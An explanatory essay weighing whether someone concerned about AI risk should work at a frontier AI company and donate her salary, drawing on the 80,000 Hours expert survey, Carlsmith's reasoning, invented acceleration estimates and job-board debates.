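A safety researcher at OpenAI proposed online that safety staff at AI companies should sign a pledge. Signers would do no capabilities work and would take on a project, including one the company called safety work, only if they thought it did more good than harm. They would also resist being swayed by the prospect of promotion or colleagues' respect, and keep in touch with safety experts outside the frontier companies. Another participant suggested that staff could instead pledge to offset the harm of capabilities work by donating to safety.

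One person guessed that people would have to donate about 100% of their salary, on average, to fully offset the harm of capabilities work. They thought a unit of safety work does perhaps 20 times as much good as a unit of capabilities work does harm, but that safety work is hard to buy. The participant who had suggested offsetting hoped that 10% might be enough. They estimated that spending on capabilities is about 1,000 times spending on safety, and thought a universal 10% pledge would bring the ratio down to 10 to 1. That would be true only if the companies spent all their money on salaries. If salaries are a quarter of their spending, the pledge would raise 2.5% of the total, and the ratio would fall to about 40 to 1.

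One writer argued that donations can't cleanly offset harmful work, because some harms are hard or impossible to express in dollars and some ways of helping the world can't make up for some ways of harming it. Another compared offsetting to a legal system that let people offset murder. A supporter of offsetting replied that very few people think capabilities work is as bad as murder, and that carbon offsets seem ethically fine.

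A more practical critic pointed out that people who work on safety at an AI company, and then donate to safety groups with the same strategy, compound any mistake they are making. If they wrongly believe that a technique makes models safer, they will promote it with both their work and their money. The critic thought donors should look for projects that hedge against the specific harm they might do. For example, an engineer who worries about speeding up AI could fund a campaign to slow it down.

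Someone else worried that donors still have a motive to earn as much as possible and do whatever the company asks. They suggested giving everything above roughly $100,000 to a random ineffective charity. This might protect an employee's judgement, but the graduate would no longer have a financial reason to take the job.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

When Joe Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic in November 2025, he gave a double-digit probability that the technology it and similar companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. He thought that nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone.

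He assumed by default that people who join an institution strengthen whatever direction it is already moving in. If it does more harm than good, they should expect to do so too. He allowed exceptions for people whose own work pushes strongly enough the other way, but said they need to judge each case separately and adjust for their own biases. He thought, without being sure, that Anthropic does more good than harm, partly because it can study frontier models, publish evidence of danger and support regulation. But he didn't treat that as decisive. He thought people he knew who worried about AI safety were right to work at institutions he considered more harmful. He admitted this was an intuition and didn't try to settle the moral question in full.

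Carlsmith's exception is hard to apply to a job taken for its pay. He joined Anthropic to help shape the character of its Claude models, and thought he could do good through the work itself. His case for taking the role didn't depend on the shares he accepted. An engineer who joins to train stronger models contributes to the company's main work, and only her donations counteract that contribution.

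Carlsmith also considered the idea that people should choose as if they were setting a policy for everyone who reasons similarly. AI developers may be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by racing but all would be better off if none did. If Anthropic were choosing for all of them, it should stop. Carlsmith replied that some developers plan to press on whatever anyone else does, so their decisions don't follow from the same reasoning as Anthropic's.

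The graduate can't use that reply so easily, because many of the other graduates who worry about AI and plan to donate probably reason as she does. If 500 of them joined a field of 5,000, they would bring dangerous AI forward by about two weeks for each year they worked. A company that loses one of them can hire the runner-up, which might cut her effect from 42 minutes to four. But companies would find it harder to replace all 500, so if the whole group made the same choice, her share of the harm would be closer to 42 minutes. Her share of the good would hardly change. If each gave an extra $249,000 a year, the total would be about $125 million, only 7% of AI safety funding in 2026, so each dollar would still do nearly as much good.

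## How the answer changes with the role, the employer and the person

The graduate speeds up AI by 42 minutes a year if she is an ordinary engineer in a field of 5,000. Some jobs speed it up by days and others by seconds, and informed people disagree about which jobs are acceptable for someone in her position. Several of their arguments come from 80,000 Hours' survey of experts. Its 11 anonymous answers fall into rough groups.

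### What the experts advised

Four of the 11 experts advised against capabilities work by default. One thought AGI was on course to arrive before anyone knew how to aim it, and that the harm of hastening it outweighed side benefits such as influencing colleagues. This expert added that people who take these jobs weaken the example that a large group of conscientious refusers would set. A second objected most to published methods, released models and impressive demonstrations that draw new competitors into the field. A third expected alignment research to be unready for the first AGI, and so thought any slowdown valuable. The fourth accepted that some capabilities research has a big enough payoff to justify it, but told readers to be sceptical.

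Another four experts would allow such work under some conditions. One favoured technical jobs at AI companies for most people early in their careers who can get them, because the skills a junior employee gains probably outweigh the harm she adds. A second would agree only if the person kept friends who worry about AI and kept reading about the risk, and would also support taking a capabilities job to lobby for safety from inside, but only in a very senior post. A third told people to avoid work on the main obstacles to AGI, even if they would learn a lot from it, and to worry much less about other machine learning work.

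The last of these four experts thinks the risk depends mainly on whether the first two to five companies to build transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake society) trust each other enough to enforce common rules. On this view, capabilities work is justified for someone who, without deceiving anyone, makes a leading company think a rival is 1% less likely to betray it. A 0.1% reduction might not be enough. The expert advises people who can't tell whether they are having this effect to stay out of capabilities research.

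Two experts thought people worry too much about speeding up AI. The one who made the estimate from conference attendance expected safety work to need knowledge from fields now classed as capabilities, and wanted people concerned about safety to spread across those fields. The other thought an engineer speeds up AI only slightly and could easily outweigh that, for instance by helping the employer do better safety research. The remaining expert wrote only about safety research that also advances capabilities, and thought it worth doing on balance.

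These counts are poor evidence of how common each view is. 80,000 Hours chose people it knew to have a range of views, and half of the 22 didn't reply. Even if the 11 who replied had been a random sample, four of them sharing a view would be consistent with anywhere from 11% to 69% of all experts holding it. The experts' reasons are more useful, and they show some agreement. The expert who objected to openness told readers to take an AI job at a company that doesn't advance the state of the art, release its work or excite newcomers. So even a strict critic would probably accept the graduate maintaining the bank's fraud filter.

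### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

80,000 Hours used the survey to write its own advice, which has since become more cautious. In June 2023, it thought that many roles advancing capabilities, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do good. It guessed that advancing capabilities was harmful in general, but told beginners they would probably have little effect either way and should give more weight to career capital. It described OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as reasonably inclined towards safety.

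80,000 Hours decided in May 2024 to revise the article because events since its publication had made the organisation more concerned about people working for these companies. The new version came out that August. Most of the events it describes happened at OpenAI. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged dishonesty, and he returned after employees threatened to leave. Several senior safety staff resigned, and their team had reportedly not received the 20% of the company's computing power that OpenAI had publicly promised it. OpenAI had also made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it by threatening them with the loss of their shares.

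The revised article leaves out the reassurance about junior roles. 80,000 Hours now thinks the overwhelming majority of jobs at frontier companies speed up AI, including jobs in sales, design and human resources, because they make the company more successful. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work if a primary effect is to speed up progress towards transformative AI while nobody knows how to build it safely.

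The rule has exceptions. Safety, security and governance staff may speed up AI a little and still reduce the risk overall. Someone may also take an ordinary job at a company if they trust its leadership and structures enough to feel very good about helping it succeed. The article doesn't quite rule out taking a slightly harmful job as training for better work later, but it warns that people can use this argument to justify unethical actions. It mentions donations as one benefit of high pay but doesn't make an exception for them.

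Later edits have updated details such as OpenAI's legal restructuring but kept the rule. Benjamin Todd still gave "it's complicated" as the short answer in The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* in May 2026. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, also from 2026, urges people who already work at frontier companies to use their expertise and influence soon, before they lose them. One of its examples is Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute.

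### Which work speeds up AI most

The cases ranked in the table are invented. If better methods and more computing power together make training ten times as effective each year, as assumed here, a 1% gain is worth about 38 hours of progress. An ordinary engineer's 42 minutes of progress corresponds to a gain of about 0.02%. The estimates for jobs that bring in money use Michael Dickens's figures of 70 cents of extra spending per dollar of revenue and about $126,000 a minute of total spending by frontier companies.

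| What one person achieves in a year | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Makes all of a leading company's training 1% more efficient | 38 hours |
| Makes post-training 1% more efficient, if it uses a third of the computing power | 13 hours |
| Raises $100 million that no frontier company would otherwise have had | 13 hours |
| Adds $5 million of revenue through a better product | 28 minutes |
| Leads an applied AI firm to spend another $100,000 on a frontier company's models | 33 seconds |
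| Completes a typical student project | Close to zero |

The money rows are probably too high, because they treat an extra dollar as if it achieved as much as the average one.

Scaling and training efficiency raise the most concern because the gains carry over to later models. 80,000 Hours thinks that scaling (training larger models on more data with more computing power) contributes the most. One surveyed expert was most worried about cheaper ways to train large models, such as better architectures, better training algorithms, less precise arithmetic and improved hardware. The expert noted that a trick matters less if it works only on today's chips or if other teams are close to finding it. If a rival would have found the trick six months later, the specialist who finds it puts the field ahead for six months. She changes the date of dangerous AI only if it arrives within those six months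 or if her company uses the head start to make further progress.

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after the first and largest stage of training, including RLHF. 80,000 Hours ranks it lower because the next generation of models depends more on scale, data and algorithms. But it made that judgement in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Companies have since put much more computing power into this kind of training, so an engineer who improves it may now speed up AI almost as much as one who works on the first stage.

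Fundraisers and publicists don't build models, but the money they attract can pay for thousands of experiments. The expert who favoured junior technical jobs warned against fundraising and publicity roles unless the person really supports the company, because these roles can advance capabilities a great deal and teach little that a safety project needs. Most of the effect comes from senior staff, and a press officer who writes routine announcements probably changes very little.

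Product engineers speed up AI mainly by increasing revenue, which attracts investment. If the new customers come from another frontier company, the two companies' combined revenue hardly changes, and the 28 minutes in the table shrinks towards zero. An applied firm, such as one that uses machine learning to read X-rays, affects the frontier mostly by paying for other companies' models. The expert who was most worried about training efficiency thought such work matters more for the problem it solves and for what the worker learns. The expert also told students not to worry, because the vast majority of their projects never matter much.

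At the top of the table, the jobs that pay more also speed up AI more, but elsewhere this often isn't true. A trading firm may pay a machine learning engineer very well for work that no AI company will use. A doctoral student who publishes a cheaper way to train large models earns little but may speed up the whole field.

Security jobs at frontier companies are another exception. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful models from theft is useful however responsible the company is. Security engineers at these companies can earn shares, as model trainers do. Someone with the right skills who is determined to earn to give at a frontier company can therefore make much of the same money in security while doing little to speed up AI.

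### The case for refusing every role

Some critics think the graduate should refuse even those jobs. One writer, who tells every engineer who asks not to join a frontier company, argues that most safety work there either improves the product or gives the companies an excuse to keep scaling. The companies favour research that helps the next release, and people who tried to change their direction from inside have mostly failed.

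The writer also rejects the usual reasons for joining. A new employee who hopes to warn the public about a danger will probably not see the most sensitive information. She can realistically blow the whistle only once, and may wait too long for evidence that outsiders will understand. The companies also offer little direct mentoring, and they are so selective that anyone they hire as a machine learning researcher could probably already do good research elsewhere. This is a strong objection to joining for the skills, but it is weaker for a talented programmer who has no research record and whom no safety group has been willing to train.

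Another critic argues that even sincere safety teams can do harm by making a company look safer than it is, so that governments and customers put less pressure on it and idealistic recruits are happier to join. A respondent doubted that investors and regulators pay enough attention to a safety team's quality for this to matter much, and added that staff who monitor a model's abilities might find something that makes outsiders more worried.

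An example with invented figures shows how much reassurance a safety team would have to give to do more harm than good. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and a law that would halve it has a 30% chance of passing. The overall risk is then 17%. If the team removes a tenth of the risk whether or not the law passes, it does harm on balance only if its reassurance cuts the law's chance of passing from 30% to below about 11%. The critic would dispute the benefit, because they think nobody can control such general systems well enough to make them safe. If the team removes no risk, any reassurance that makes the law less likely to pass does harm on balance.

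Todd thinks much of the disagreement depends on how likely people think a catastrophe is. Those who see almost no hope in alignment research want an indefinite pause, which joining a frontier company does nothing to bring about. Those who expect humanity to survive, but want to improve the odds, are much keener on working inside these companies. Todd finds it frightening to imagine that nobody worried about safety works at the leading companies. But he thinks most people who disagree with their employer's mission leave within a couple of years. He also thinks it is very convenient to conclude that the most useful job is at a famous company that pays well.

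Most of these replies to the refusers defend people who do safety work, so they don't help an engineer who joins to train stronger models and donate her salary. To answer the refusers, she has to show that she speeds up AI only a little and donates a lot, or that her particular employer should move faster.

### Which jobs to advertise

Critics have also challenged 80,000 Hours for listing selected openings at frontier companies on its job board. 80,000 Hours states that a listing endorses the role, not the organisation. *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board*, a post from July 2024, called OpenAI manipulative and reckless and argued that the board should stop supplying it with talent. The post accepted that some people might do good there, but argued that they would need unusual skill and a clear plan for dealing with the company's culture, and that a public job board can't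 select for either.

One participant in the discussion questioned whom a listing would help, arguing that anyone qualified for safety research at OpenAI has already heard of the company, so the listing mainly encourages people who were hesitating. The participant made an exception for security specialists, who might not have thought of applying. Another commenter agreed that the safety listings had little value, but thought they did little harm for the same reason. By then the board had limited its OpenAI listings to security and direct safety work, and it later reworded its warnings about the company.

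The argument came up again when 80,000 Hours launched a video channel. In the discussion of *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, an academic who works on AI safety said the channel's first long video linked to the job board, where three of the top five jobs were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The academic thought that years of such advice had drawn the most ethically motivated people away from universities, which could have provided independent critics and government advisers. They suggested listing risky jobs separately, or asking readers to complete a short questionnaire first, as some investment firms do before selling risky assets. In reply to a similar complaint, the head of the job board said its policy is not to list capabilities roles at frontier companies.

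A related complaint is that the board mixes jobs that do good directly with jobs meant mainly as training. In an informal online poll with 140 votes, 55% of respondents said they had not known this and thought it important. Barnes, who runs the board, has since replied that it tags the training jobs "Career development" and explains them in its FAQ. But a beginner who arrives from a video may not notice the tag.

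### Three people

Three invented people show how much the answer can vary. The figures use Sempere's median price for reducing risk and, as in the break-even formula, an assumed 1 percentage point of added risk for each year of acceleration.

Someone in her first job builds software that summarises patients' records for hospitals, using a model her employer rents from a frontier company. If her work adds $100,000 a year to what her employer pays for the model, she speeds up AI by 33 seconds and can make up for the harm by donating about $2,800 a year. That harm is too small to decide the matter, so she should choose the job mainly for its pay and what it teaches her. The expert who proposed the test of trust between companies also thought basic capabilities work at a small firm was probably fine if it didn't advance the state of the art. Her answer would change if the firm began to train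 powerful general models of its own, particularly if it released them for anyone to copy.

The case is very different for a gifted specialist who makes a frontier company's training 1% more efficient every year. She speeds up AI by 38 hours a year and would have to donate about $11.6 million a year to break even. Giving $1 million a year more than she could in another job would be enough only if $2.3 million could reduce the risk by 0.01 percentage points, which is cheaper than any of the opportunities priced earlier. She should turn the job down, and safety groups that are short of experienced staff would probably be glad to have her.

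Good evidence that the world is safer when her company is ahead could reverse that answer. Speeding the company up would then reduce the risk even before she donated anything. The expert who thought alignment research would not be ready in time called this argument an irresponsible excuse, and employees are badly placed to judge it. 80,000 Hours warns that a company's staff tend to already believe in its decisions, and advises giving more weight to costly actions, such as large expenditures, than to public statements. Todd suggests checking what the leaders did when a decision was hard and whether they kept their commitments.

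The software engineer at the payments company doesn't work on AI, so her donations don't have to offset any harm from speeding it up. She gives $95,000 a year, which reduces existential risk by about 0.36 in a million. Barnes considers earning to give the best option for many people, and this engineer is a good example. An offer from a frontier company would be a weak reason for her to move, since even the best-paid engineer's extra donations would barely offset the harm of working there.

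An offer from a safety group might be a much better reason, if she would do the job far better than the next candidate. According to Todd, METR has about 20 useful projects it would like to do but can manage only two or three, because it needs more engineers. If she made even one more project possible, she would probably do more good there than by giving $95,000.

### Precautions

The expert who favoured junior technical jobs advises someone taking a frontier job to ask, before accepting, whether a safety team has room, since some people can move their role towards safety even when the company first offered something else. But 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety roles to try out for different ones. Anyone taking such a job should also find out what leaving would cost them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns, gave up shares worth 85% of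 his family's wealth to keep the freedom to criticise it. According to the academic who objected to the job board, though, he seems to have lost them only temporarily.

Savings make it easier to leave a job. A 2023 article by 80,000 Hours recommended having enough to live on for 6 to 12 months. Someone who spends $80,000 a year would need $40,000 to $80,000, and should save that before giving away most of her salary. The article also said that people who are unusually sensitive to incentives and social pressure shouldn't work at these companies.

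Once she has started, she should keep friends whose income doesn't depend on the company. One of the experts who worried less about acceleration suggested spending at least 95% of her working time doing the job well, because colleagues listen more to criticism from a high performer. She could use the rest to ask why the company makes its decisions and to object when she is uncomfortable. She should also watch for changes in her own work. An engineer who joined to test models for dangerous abilities might find after a reorganisation that she spends most of her time making models faster.

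Standards can slip gradually, so Todd recommends that she have close friends who are willing to confront her, and that she commit in writing to what she will do in particular circumstances. For instance, she might write that she'll resign if she hasn't applied for a safety job within two years, and give those friends a copy.
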